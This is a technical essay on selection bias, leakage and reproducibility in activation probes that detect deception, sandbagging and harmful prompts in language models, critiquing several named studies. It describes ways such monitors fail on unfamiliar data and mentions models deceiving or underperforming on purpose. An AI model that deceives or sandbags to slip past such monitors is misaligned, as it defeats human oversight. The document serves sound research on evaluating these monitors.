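| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 480 | 3.02 | 8.6 points | 9.9 points |
| 5,760 | 3.71 | 10.5 points | 11.8 points |

With 480 configurations, the makers would report an accuracy of about 88.6% for a detector that gets 80% on new data. Using the exact binomial distribution lowers the inflation by about half a point, because an accuracy of 80% has less room above it than below. The last row adds two probe types, standardisation on or off, and three prompt wordings, which makes the search twelve times as large but adds only 1.9 points. The inflation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of configurations, so the first ten configurations account for more than half of the full grid's inflation.

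More validation data reduces the inflation faster. With 2,000 examples, σ falls to 0.9 points and the expected optimism for 480 configurations falls to 2.7 points. The inflation is also smaller when the configurations clearly differ in quality. If one had a true accuracy of 95% and the others 80%, it would be selected almost every time and its score would need hardly any correction.

Shuffling the labels isolates the effect. No configuration can then do better than 50% on new data, but the best of 480 independent ones would still score about 60.7% on 200 validation examples. A shuffled-label control can reveal this inflation only if it repeats the whole search, including the choice of layer.

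The Gaussian formula works less well near a perfect score. For an AUROC of 0.96 with the standard error of 0.014 calculated earlier, it would put the best of 480 just above 1, which is impossible. Errors at such high scores are skewed, so the inflation is smaller than the formula gives.

### Configurations that make the same mistakes

The scores of real configurations are far from independent because they all come from the same validation responses. Probes at layers 17 and 18, for example, tend to misclassify the same responses. An easy validation set raises every configuration's score, which doesn't affect which one is selected.

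Suppose the errors of every pair of configurations have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the independent part affects which configuration wins, so the expected optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, it falls from 8.6 points to 2.7.

The correlation can be worked out from how often two configurations disagree. If two detectors have the same true accuracy a and give different verdicts on a share f of the examples, the difference between their accuracies has variance f/n. It also equals 2σ²(1 − ρ), with σ² = a(1 − a)/n. Setting the two equal gives

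1 − ρ = f / (2a(1 − a))

If two detectors each have an accuracy of 0.80, ρ is 0.9 when they disagree on 3.2% of the examples, or about 6 of the 200. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32%.

In a real grid, correlations are high between neighbouring layers and neighbouring values of λ, and lower between distant ones. Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), layers 17 to 21 had the five best cross-validation scores, all above 0.93. Cho and colleagues found that probes from the same stretch of layers have similar weights, with an average similarity of 0.81. A grid of 480 configurations may therefore behave like a few dozen independent ones, though the number depends on the model and the data.

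A bootstrap can estimate the optimism of an actual grid without assuming anything about correlation. Researchers resample the 200 validation examples, pick the probe that scores best on the resample, and score it on the examples the resample left out. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many rounds, estimates the optimism. The probes need to be rescored in each round but not retrained.

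### Four ways to choose and report

Whether selection optimism reaches the published number depends on which data the team uses for the choice and which for the report.

| Data used for the choice | Data used for the reported score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation folds inside the training set | Test set | Unbiased estimate for the chosen detector |
| Validation set | Test set | The same, but fewer examples remain for training |
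| Held-out folds | The same held-out folds | Too high by the selection optimism |
| Test set, often only for the layer | The same test set | The best result available to someone who already knew the answers |

Researchers often call the last kind of result an "oracle" score. If the paper labels it as such, it is a legitimate reference point, for instance for showing how much a better selection rule could improve the score. It is wrong as a detector's headline score, because nobody choosing a layer for new data has the labels.

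The third and fourth practices have the same statistical flaw but inflate the score by different amounts. If the invented detector were tuned with five-fold cross-validation on all 1,000 responses, σ would be 1.3 points and the score of the best of 480 independent configurations would be 3.8 points too high. If everything else were tuned properly but the best of 32 layers were picked on the 200 test responses, the score would be up to 5.9 points too high. Choosing only the layer on the test set can therefore inflate the score more than running the whole grid on a larger sample.

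### A fresh test set does not repair a poor choice

Testing the winner on data that played no part in the search removes the optimistic bias from the reported score, but the search may still have picked a mediocre configuration. Suppose the true accuracies of the 480 configurations follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and validation error adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the winner scores about 90.5% on average. Only a third of the variance in the scores reflects real differences, so a third of the winner's 10.5-point lead over the mean is real. Its true accuracy is about 83.5%, while the best configuration in the grid has a true accuracy of about 86.0%.

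On average, the test score would be the correct 83.5%, but it would not show the 2.5 points lost through the poor choice. The test score also has sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way for 200 test responses. If the team changes the grid after a disappointing test score and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, distinguish choosing a worse classifier from reporting an inflated score. Both can happen when a search overfits the validation criterion, much as a classifier overfits its training data. They compared kernel classifiers that had one width for all input features with ones that had a separate width for each feature. The second kind can match the first by setting all its widths equal, so with a perfect search it would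 never do worse. In practice it often had a lower cross-validation error but a higher test error, because the extra settings fitted noise. They found that such losses can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms, and argue that a selection criterion needs low variance as much as low bias.

A search over layers and λ is modest by this standard, and much less risky than tuning a separate scale for each of an activation's 4,096 numbers. Even so, a team with very little validation data may benefit from fixing some settings in advance. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, only 0.011 below the score from the best layer chosen in hindsight.

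### Scores as a function of the search budget

Two methods are hard to compare if one team tried 10 configurations and the other 500. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score for every budget instead of a single maximum. An experimenter tries B configurations at random and sorts their validation scores from v₁, the lowest, to v_B. The expected best of n tries is then

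Σ vᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

because (i/B)ⁿ is the probability that n random draws from the B scores all fall at or below vᵢ. Suppose five configurations score 0.70, 0.74, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.82. The expected best is 0.764 for one try, 0.788 for two and 0.810 for five. The last figure is below 0.82 because the formula allows the same configuration to come up twice.

The ranking of methods can change with the number of hyperparameter settings tried. In one published example, which sorts film reviews into five sentiment classes, logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about 10 tries, and a convolutional neural network had the higher score beyond that. If a paper reported only the best result of a large search, the network would look like the better choice even for teams that can run only a few tries.

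The curve uses validation scores, so it includes selection optimism. If all 480 configurations of the invented detector had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the curve would still climb from 80% to nearly 89%, even though no configuration is better than another. Plotting the test score of the configuration selected at each budget would show how much of the climb is real improvement. In this case, the test scores would form a flat line at 80%.

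### Nested cross-validation

With only 1,000 responses, setting aside 200 for validation and 200 for testing leaves little for training. Nested cross-validation uses every response for all three purposes, but never for selection and scoring in the same round:

1. Divide the questions into five outer folds, with all responses to a question in one fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining questions into three inner folds.
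4. Train and score all 480 configurations by cross-validation on the inner folds, and choose the best.
5. Train the chosen configuration on everything outside the fold set aside, and fix its threshold there too.
6. Score it on the fold set aside.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Every estimate or choice based on the data has to be made inside the loop. An experimenter who standardises the activations with the mean and variance of all 1,000 responses, or picks the layer before the loop begins, has already used data from the outer folds.

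The procedure trains 5 × (3 × 480 + 1) = 7,205 probes. At one second each on saved activations, that takes two hours.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure of searching and then training performs when applied to about 800 responses. It does not measure one fixed probe, because each outer fold may choose a different configuration. To get a detector, the team runs the search once more on all the data, and can expect the detector to do about as well or slightly better. If the five folds choose layers 9, 17, 17, 24 and 30, the average score is still valid, but these choices do not support a claim that the model represents deception at layer 17. The five training sets also share most of their data, so the usual standard error computed from the five scores tends to be too small.

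To measure how much selection inflates a score, a team can subtract each outer score from the winning inner score in the same round. Cho and colleagues instead compared their nested score, for which the inner loop chose the number of dimensions to which they reduced the activations, with the score from a fixed choice of 8 dimensions. The fixed choice scored 0.005 higher on Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower on GPT-2-Large, and they conclude that selection does not inflate their results. But the fixed choice involves no selection, so the difference shows how much tuning the dimension helps or hurts, rather than how much selection inflates the score. Their main text also mentions selecting the layer, but the detailed protocol searches only over dimensions, so the inflation from taking the best of up to 48 layers remains unmeasured.

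### Keeping related responses together

Cross-validation requires held-out responses that are new to the probe. A random split doesn't ensure this when the dataset holds several versions of one answer. Cho and colleagues made five versions of each TruthfulQA answer with openings such as "Simply put" and "In other words". The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer, so a held-out version is almost the same as one the probe was trained on.

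Keeping all versions of a question in the same fold avoids this problem. With this split, a probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on its training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. If the 8,170 versions had been split at random, the score would probably have fallen between the two, and it would have reflected recognition of familiar questions as much as detection of errors.

Splitting an honest answer and its deceptive partner between the training and test sets can lower a probe's score, because the two share a question but have opposite labels. If only the deceptive answer is in the training set, the probe may learn to associate the question's topic with deception and then tend to misclassify the honest answer in the test set. If both are in the training set, the topic occurs once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. Random splits can therefore raise or lower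 a score, depending on whether the related examples they separate share a label.

Leakage also distorts the search. When validation folds contain near-copies of the training data, configurations that memorise, such as probes with weak regularisation, score too well. The search may then choose a setting that does badly on new questions, even if the final test set is clean. Cho and colleagues group the outer folds of their nested check by question but not the inner ones, so leakage does not inflate the reported score, though the chosen setting may not be the best one available.

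In scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` keeps groups together, and `StratifiedGroupKFold` also balances the labels. `StratifiedKFold` balances the labels but can split a group across folds. Many functions use it by default when the user supplies only a number of folds, so passing `cv=5` can cause a leak.

### How recent papers choose their settings

Lee and colleagues developed LayerMix to avoid choosing a probe's layer by its score on held-out data. It scores a logistic-regression probe at every layer by cross-validation inside the training folds, then averages the predictions of probes trained at the five best layers. Scoring the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. Over three models and three datasets, LayerMix had a mean AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single layer that did best on the held-out data. This is good evidence that choosing layers on test data is unnecessary,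 because LayerMix did at least as well without using the test labels.

The gain of 0.002 is too small to recommend the averaging itself, although it was statistically significant in six of the nine conditions. When Lee and colleagues reran the pipeline with five outer and three inner folds, the scores moved by up to 0.010. They describe this as negligible, but it is five times the gain. A change of folds probably moves both methods in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel the gain, but the third decimal of any of these scores carries little information.

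LayerMix leaves other choices outside the loop. Lee and colleagues support C = 0.001 with a sweep on the same three datasets, where they also compared different numbers of layers before settling on five. The choice of C matters more than the layer method. On instruction-tuned models, moving from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the oracle probe's AUROC by 0.022. With thousands of examples, a gain that large is unlikely to be luck. A search inside the training folds would probably have found a similar value, but the published procedure still requires the user to supply C.

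A bigger concern is that the paper describes stratified folds but no grouping by question. Its TruthfulQA data has 4,135 examples, and the benchmark has 817 questions, so there are about five answers per question. Under random five-fold splitting, an answer with four others to the same question has at least one of them in the training data more than 99% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.953 for the oracle layer, while Cho and colleagues, who grouped by question, report 0.92. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the regularisation or the number of answers.

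Kumar chooses C from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 by cross-validation on the training set only, so that choice cannot inflate the test score. For the choice of layer, the description of the method does not specify whether Kumar used the validation set or the test set to rank the layers left after excluding the first 30%. The released code could show which set was used.

On Kumar's main dataset, the headline AUROC hardly depends on which data was used to choose the layer. Every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996, and the reported best layers had between 0.998 and 1.000, so even choosing the layer on the test set could have added less than 0.004. The choice of layer matters more for tests on other kinds of text, where layers that tie on the original data can give very different results.

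Some of Kumar's honest and deceptive pairs also seem to have been divided between splits. Of the 400 test responses for the 4-billion-parameter model, 241 belong to the group where the model lied successfully and 159 to the group where it did not. If both members of a pair always belong to the same group, keeping pairs together would have made both counts even numbers. Under a random 60/20/20 split, about 60% of test responses would have their partner in the training set. Because partners have opposite labels, this would more likely lower the scores than raise them, and scores of 0.998 can't have been lowered by much.

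Bajwa and Poesio's procedure avoids both uncertainties. They choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training set only, keeping pairs together, and take the earliest layer if several tie. For deception, layers 12 and 13 both had a perfect AUROC and all layers from 11 to 20 had at least 0.996, so the tie rule selected layer 12. They rank the layers with a single mass-mean probe, then test all five of their probes at the chosen layer. This limits the search to 32 configurations but gives mass-mean probes a slight advantage, which they acknowledge.

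### The threshold is also a choice

A threshold that allows 1% false positives depends on very few examples. With 200 honest responses, it allows two false positives, so the third-highest honest score determines the threshold. If a detector with a fixed threshold flags two of 200 honest responses, the exact binomial 95% interval for its true false-positive rate is 0.12% to 3.6%.

When the team sets the threshold on those same responses, the true rate is also too high on average. The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 intervals, and a new honest response is equally likely to fall into any of them. A threshold at the third-highest score has three intervals above it, so the average false-positive rate on new responses is 3/201, or 1.5%, compared with the target of 1%. The true rate falls between 0.3% and 3.6% in 95% of cases. With the invented detector's 100 honest validation responses, the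 average rate is 2/101, about twice the target.

This uncertainty also affects the detection rate. The bell-curve detector from the previous section, which catches about 56% of deceptive responses at a true false-positive rate of 1%, would catch about 40% at 0.3% and about 75% at 3.6%. Two teams using the same probe but different samples of 200 honest responses could therefore publish very different detection rates without either making a mistake.

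Bajwa and Poesio leave the detection rate at 1% false positives blank for every test set with fewer than 100 negatives (honest responses). One of these sets has only 27, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 3.7%. The cut-off of 100 is a minimum, since a set of that size still allows only one false alarm at a 1% rate. Estimating a false positive rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 honest responses.

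Thresholds chosen for accuracy have a milder form of the same problem. If a detector scores responses at random and its threshold is fixed, Youden's J averages zero. If the experimenter instead picks the threshold that maximises J on 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, the average rises to 0.08, or a balanced accuracy of 54%. Setting the threshold on validation data and measuring both error rates on the test set removes this bias. The measured false-positive rate will then rarely be exactly 1%, so a paper that reports exactly 1% on its test set has usually set the threshold on that same set.

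## When the chosen settings do not suit other data

If the validation examples differ in kind from the data the detector will be used on, the search finds the best setting for the wrong data. The choice can then be poor even when the validation score is accurate. Adding more examples of the same kind does not fix this, although it does reduce selection optimism, which comes from having too few validation examples.

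Suppose the makers of the invented detector validate it on templated sentences such as "The capital of Peru is Lima", which the model states under an instruction to be honest or to lie. They then run the detector on real dialogue. With unlimited test data, two of the layers would have these AUROCs:

| | Templated sentences | Real dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Layer 20 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

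Layer 5 might mainly reflect which words occur in the prompt. The templates always use the same words for the instruction to lie, so a probe can succeed on them by recognising those words, but real dialogue rarely contains those words.

With 100 deceptive and 100 honest validation sentences, the standard errors at the two layers are about 0.007 and 0.012. If these errors were independent, validation would select layer 20 by chance about one time in twelve. With 2,000 sentences it would almost never select layer 20, so a larger validation set makes choosing the wrong layer more likely. Nested cross-validation would not reveal the problem either, because its outer folds contain the same templates.

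### Layers 4 and 5 of a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight published probes flag falsehoods that a language model states while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each probe, they held out part of its training data and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on that part, taking the earliest layer if there was a tie. On Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this gave layers between 18 and 34 for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

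One of the two probes is the one described in the first section, whose training data pairs true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The held-out examples contain the same two instructions, so a probe can separate them by the wording alone. Several layers probably tied for the best score, in which case the rule picked the lowest layer. The other probe, called self-description, comes from a single pair of answers, "Yes" and "No", to the question "Are you being deceptive?" A probe at almost any layer can separate those two answers.

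For these two probes, von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers that did best on role-playing dialogues from earlier work (layers 22 and 36). The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones. In the last three tests, they built the data so that truth conflicts with something a probe might mistake for it.

| Test | Honesty instructions, layer 4 | Honesty instructions, layer 22 | Self-description, layer 5 | Self-description, layer 36 |
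|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer under the prompt that produced it | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers under the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| True answer is the less likely one | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| True answer contradicts the character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| True answer breaks a formatting instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

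The early layers mostly give scores near chance. The later layers separate the answers far more strongly, but often in the wrong direction. For the first probe, the average distance from chance (0.5) rises from 0.05 to 0.22, but the average AUROC falls from 0.54 to 0.52, so the new layer does not make the probe better at detecting truth. Layer 22 is better in two tests and worse in three. A score of 0.170 means that the probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful when that answer follows the formatting instruction.

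### Changing the rule after the fact

Von Klinski and colleagues had good grounds for the exception. One can see that a layer is implausibly early before computing any test score, the role-playing dialogues are not part of their test data, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had originally chosen layers in the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues also describe the change as an advantage for the two probes and publish the results for both layers. Since they argue that existing probes fail, helping two of those probes works against their conclusion.

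The exception still makes the comparison uneven, because two probes used a layer chosen on role-play data, which resembles the test data, while the others used a layer chosen on their own training data. Choosing every probe's layer by each rule in turn would show whether the ranking of probes depends on the rule.

A team that changes its selection rule should report the original rule, the setting selected with it, the reason for the change and the results under both rules. The team should also say whether anyone had seen test scores before the change. If so, the new result is exploratory, because the team might have kept the old rule if the scores had been better. The team can then test whether the improvement is real by scoring a fresh test set once under the new rule.

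### Probes that learn the form of a prompt

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined why probes for harmful requests do well on familiar data. They trained support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, on the last token's activation at the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In their main table, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven models when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, one harmless and one harmful.

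They then tested the probes on three other datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of them. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, and the probes classified 79.2% to 95.2% of them as harmless. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. Changing the threshold is unlikely to make such a probe separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

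Several controls suggest that the probes had learned surface patterns:

- A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the familiar data.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions.
- When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 82.7–100% of them.
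- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40–80%.

The paraphrasing result may have occurred because GPT-4o removed the phrasing typical of harmful requests, or because it made the text resemble the harmless training set, Alpaca, whose instructions also came from an OpenAI model. Either way, the probe responded to the form of the text. The information about harm was available, since three of the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly.

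Choosing a different layer would not have solved this. In a comparison of the first, middle and last layers of three models, the middle layer always had the best accuracy on familiar data, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. On AdvBench, every layer missed more than half of the harmful requests. The middle layer beat the last layer by 4.2 points on Gemma and 2.6 on Qwen but was 10 points worse on Llama.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deception. Probes trained on one source had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 when tested on three other kinds of deception. Probes trained on the target data itself, using only 100 directions in activation space, had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the necessary information, but the original probes had learned directions that did not generalize to the other data.

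### When another layer does help

Kumar tested whether probes transfer poorly between three deception datasets because they read the wrong layer. He retrained the source probe at the layer that worked best for probes trained on the target dataset. This lowered the mean AUROC from 0.711 to 0.663 on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 0.602 to 0.574 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that the datasets involve different directions, whichever layer the probe reads.

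The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The best layer for a probe trained on the target data may not be the best for one trained on other data. The starting averages also do not match Kumar's own table of transfer results, where the corresponding scores average 0.575 and 0.418.

Another of his experiments suggests that the choice of layer can matter a great deal. He told the models to answer in styles such as slang or Shakespearean English. On four of these styles, a probe at layer 27 of the largest model had a mean AUROC of 0.485. He later chose the layer again while training with styled responses, and this time got layer 34. A probe at that layer reached 0.921 when trained only on unstyled responses, and 0.983 when he added four other styles to its training data. Probes at both layers are nearly perfect on unstyled responses, so he could not have seen the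 difference in the original validation data.

Kumar credits the more varied training data for the recovery, but by these numbers the change of layer accounts for 0.436 of the total gain of 0.498. That share is uncertain because some other detail of the set-up may also have changed. The 4-billion-parameter model's unaugmented scores differ between the two experiments as well (0.778 and 0.916), and Kumar gives a new layer as the reason only for the largest model.

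### Checking whether a ranking holds

A team can test how much its choice of settings depends on the examples it used. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 probes for Gemma 2 9B, each trained with instructions about a different type of deception, such as concealment or forgery. The researchers randomly split each evaluation dataset in half ten times, each time picking the best probe on one half and checking its rank on the other.

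Overall, the probe that won on one half also won on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. On a dataset where the model follows an instruction to deceive, the same probe won on all ten splits, and the rankings on the two halves had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was only 0.20 on a dataset where the model repeats a lie about world knowledge.

Each dataset has about 200 responses, so size does not explain the difference. The probes perform poorly on the second dataset, where the baseline has an AUROC of 0.565. An AUROC of 0.6 on half of that dataset has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance can easily reverse the order of similar probes. Success on all ten splits is also weaker evidence than success in ten separate experiments, since every split reuses the same responses.

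The makers of the invented detector could run the check on their 480 configurations without training any new probes:

1. Save every configuration's score for every validation response.
2. Split the questions into random halves, keeping all responses to a question together.
3. Rank the configurations by AUROC on each half.
4. Compute the rank correlation, and note how far the first half's winner falls below the best configuration on the second half.
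5. Repeat with about 100 splits.

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's, which for K configurations without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. If five layers rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one half and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The loss in step 4 is needed because a low correlation is harmless when the scores are nearly tied.

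Splitting one dataset shows only how much the chosen settings vary by chance. A team can check whether they suit other data by ranking the configurations on two different sources, such as templated sentences and dialogue. If the ranking is stable within each source but differs between them, the best setting depends on the kind of data. If the ranking is unstable within a source, the team needs more examples to tell whether the kind of data matters.

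The check should cover other settings as well as the layer. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. They compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so this doesn't show that a very early layer would work as well.

### Selecting with several datasets

The simplest remedy is to validate on data from a different source than the training data. In the invented example, a small set of dialogues would show that layer 5 was a poor choice. But the new source has to differ in the ways that matter, and the team may not know what those are. Kramár and colleagues validated on a separate distribution that contained only short prompts, and missed seeds that did much better on their varied test data.

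Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation depends less on a single lucky choice of source dataset. The experimenter trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to probes for malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts in 17 groups. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. Eleven of the 17 groups contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict their labels by recognising the dataset. A classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy.

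The same procedure can choose a layer by taking the one with the best average over the left-out datasets. But an average can hide that the best setting differs between datasets. On HarmBench, accuracy was 65% with the last token before the model's reply and 43% with the last token of the user's message. On a set of email attacks, it was 29% and 71%, respectively.

Leave-one-dataset-out scores that are used to choose a setting become validation scores, and they tend to be too high because the setting was picked for scoring well on them. For his comparison of four models, Fomin selected each model's layer and token position by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy and then reported leave-one-dataset-out results. This probably makes the drop look slightly smaller than it is, so it doesn't weaken his argument.

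Nested cross-validation with whole datasets as the outer folds avoids the problem. Each probe trained without datasets A and B can be used twice, scored on B when A is the held-out test set and on A when B is. Seventeen datasets form 136 pairs, so a search over 32 layers requires training 4,352 probes, plus a final one for each held-out dataset, 17 in all.

Even then, the number of datasets limits what the result can show. Fomin's accuracies on individual datasets run from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Their average of 80.6% has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the expected accuracy on a new dataset from the same population, however many prompts each dataset holds. Fomin's 95% interval for the AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, accounts only for the sampling of prompts. He also warns that datasets built by similar methods make the test too easy, and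 that the method does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers.

### Averaging layers or fixing one in advance

Averaging the scores from several layers makes a bad choice of layer less harmful. If the scores at layers 5 and 20 were normally distributed with equal variance, averaging them would give an AUROC on real dialogue of about 0.87 with independent errors and 0.82 with an error correlation of 0.5. Both are below layer 20's 0.90 but far above layer 5's 0.62.

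Averaging layers helps on other data only if the layers are far apart. LayerMix, described in the previous section, averages the five layers with the best cross-validation scores. If templated data favours early layers, all five may be early ones that fail together. Averaging evenly spaced layers avoids this but includes some weak layers.

Fixing the layer in advance avoids the search, and Lee and colleagues found that using the middle layer reduced performance only slightly on their datasets. But a default usually comes from someone else's search. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, uses layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B because Fomin found late layers competitive, and repeats the comparison of layers on its own 29 datasets. This check is reasonable, but Fomin's datasets and these 29 are all public sets of attacks and harmless prompts, so they may share the same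 bias. A default can also fail on another model. Fomin's probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on agents, but those on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Tuning on the target data

The most reliable way to find a setting that suits the target data is to test the candidate settings on that data. A few labels are enough to avoid a gross error. With 25 deceptive and 25 honest dialogues, the gap between layer 20 (0.90) and layer 5 (0.62) is about three standard errors, so layer 20 would almost certainly score higher. Distinguishing a layer at 0.90 from one at 0.88 would take thousands of dialogues.

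The main objection to choosing settings on the target source is that it turns the target into validation data. Testing on other dialogues from the same source gives an unbiased score, but that score applies to a detector tuned for that source and is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar data. This may be enough for a company that knows where its detector will run, but researchers who claim that a probe generalises have to keep at least one whole source out of every choice, including informal ones made after looking at results.

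For their main comparison, Natarajan and colleagues set aside 50 responses from each of three evaluation datasets, used them to pick one probe, and tested it on all ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the baseline. Three of the ten datasets supplied the selection data, so only the other seven test the choice on unfamiliar data.

They also picked the best probe for each dataset using its test labels, which gave an average of 0.797. They present this average as an upper limit, but part of it is luck. On the dataset with the unstable ranking, the standard error is about 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes could score up to 0.07 too high.

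Researchers can sometimes choose a probe using a description of the target data instead of labeled examples. When Natarajan and colleagues generated test data for each of the 16 types of deception, the probe trained for that type beat the baseline in 12 cases, lost to it in 4, and ranked among the top three in 8. This method leaves the whole target dataset available for testing, but it works only if the team can name the kind of deception in advance.

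## What a paper must report for its detector to be reproducible

When a second team reruns a detector and gets a different score, it has to work out whether it made a mistake, changed an important setting or saw ordinary variation. It can do this only if the original paper reported the settings and how much the score varies. Recent reruns of safety probes give some idea of which missing details make this difficult.

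### Attempts to rerun detectors

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published their probes' scores as well as their code. The researcher who ran the informal experiment in the section on random seeds recalculated nine published AUROCs from those scores and matched all nine exactly. This confirms the last step of the pipeline, from scores to AUROC, but doesn't check the labels, activations or probe weights, because any error in those would already be in the scores.

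The same researcher then built a similar pipeline for five smaller models, whose activations are the wrong length for the released probe. As a control, the researcher ran the role-playing probe described earlier on Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.9365, just below the pass mark of 0.94. That mark was somewhat arbitrary, since the original result came from a model almost nine times as large. The researcher went ahead, partly because the AUROC rose steadily with model size (0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), whereas it would have been about 0.5 if the activations had been extracted incorrectly.

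That argument rules out a complete failure but not a partial one, and the pipeline did contain a bug. Some training dialogues already included the opening words of the assistant's reply. Instead of continuing that reply, the code started a new assistant message, which changed the formatting tokens and could have changed every activation after them. The researcher found the error only during a follow-up experiment.

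The follow-up examined why probes trained on role-playing dialogues ranked sandbagging responses, in which a model underperforms on purpose, the wrong way round. To test whether response format was a cause, the researcher replaced each of 912 responses with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, and scored both versions on Llama-3.2-3B. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, in both training and testing, and another averaged only the last four tokens.

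| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The replacement raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and the researcher had fixed this comparison before analysing the model. Correcting the bug only reduced the difference to 0.395. If a paper reported the layer, probe type and AUROC but not the pooling rule, a second team could easily reach the opposite conclusion about response format. The effect may not be general, because on Gemma-2-9B the replacement made almost no difference when the probe averaged the whole response.

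The sandbagging questions came from several source datasets, and a score based only on a question's source reached an AUROC of 0.946. The probes may or may not rely on the source, and other teams can test this only if the released files list the source of every example.

Bajwa and Poesio reused the regularisation and normalisation of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. Their best AUROC on the role-playing data was 0.706, compared with 0.964 in the original work on a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest model size as a plausible explanation, but they also used 8-bit weights, a proportionally deeper layer and different test responses. Although both test sets are called "Roleplaying", theirs has 742 examples, made up of a prepared honest answer and a prepared deceptive one for each of 371 scenarios, while the original has 287 dialogues containing the larger model's own answers.

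Model size seems an even less convincing explanation for the low score of their high-stakes probe. Its AUROC was 0.755 on a set where McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model. As Bajwa and Poesio note, McKenzie and colleagues also measured the effect of size and got 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion. That gain of 0.029 is about a seventh of the gap, although it may have been measured on different test data. Running the small model with the original pipeline, then changing one setting at a time, would show which settings account for the rest.

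Khatri and Chan (2026) reran safety probes on several model families. According to Khatri, they found that changing the batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged, which agrees with Khatri's own measurements. This result is about activations, so it doesn't by itself show that a probe's score carries over from one family to another. Such reruns are useful because some safety probes have been tried on only one model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content, all with final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It states that transfer to other models is untested.

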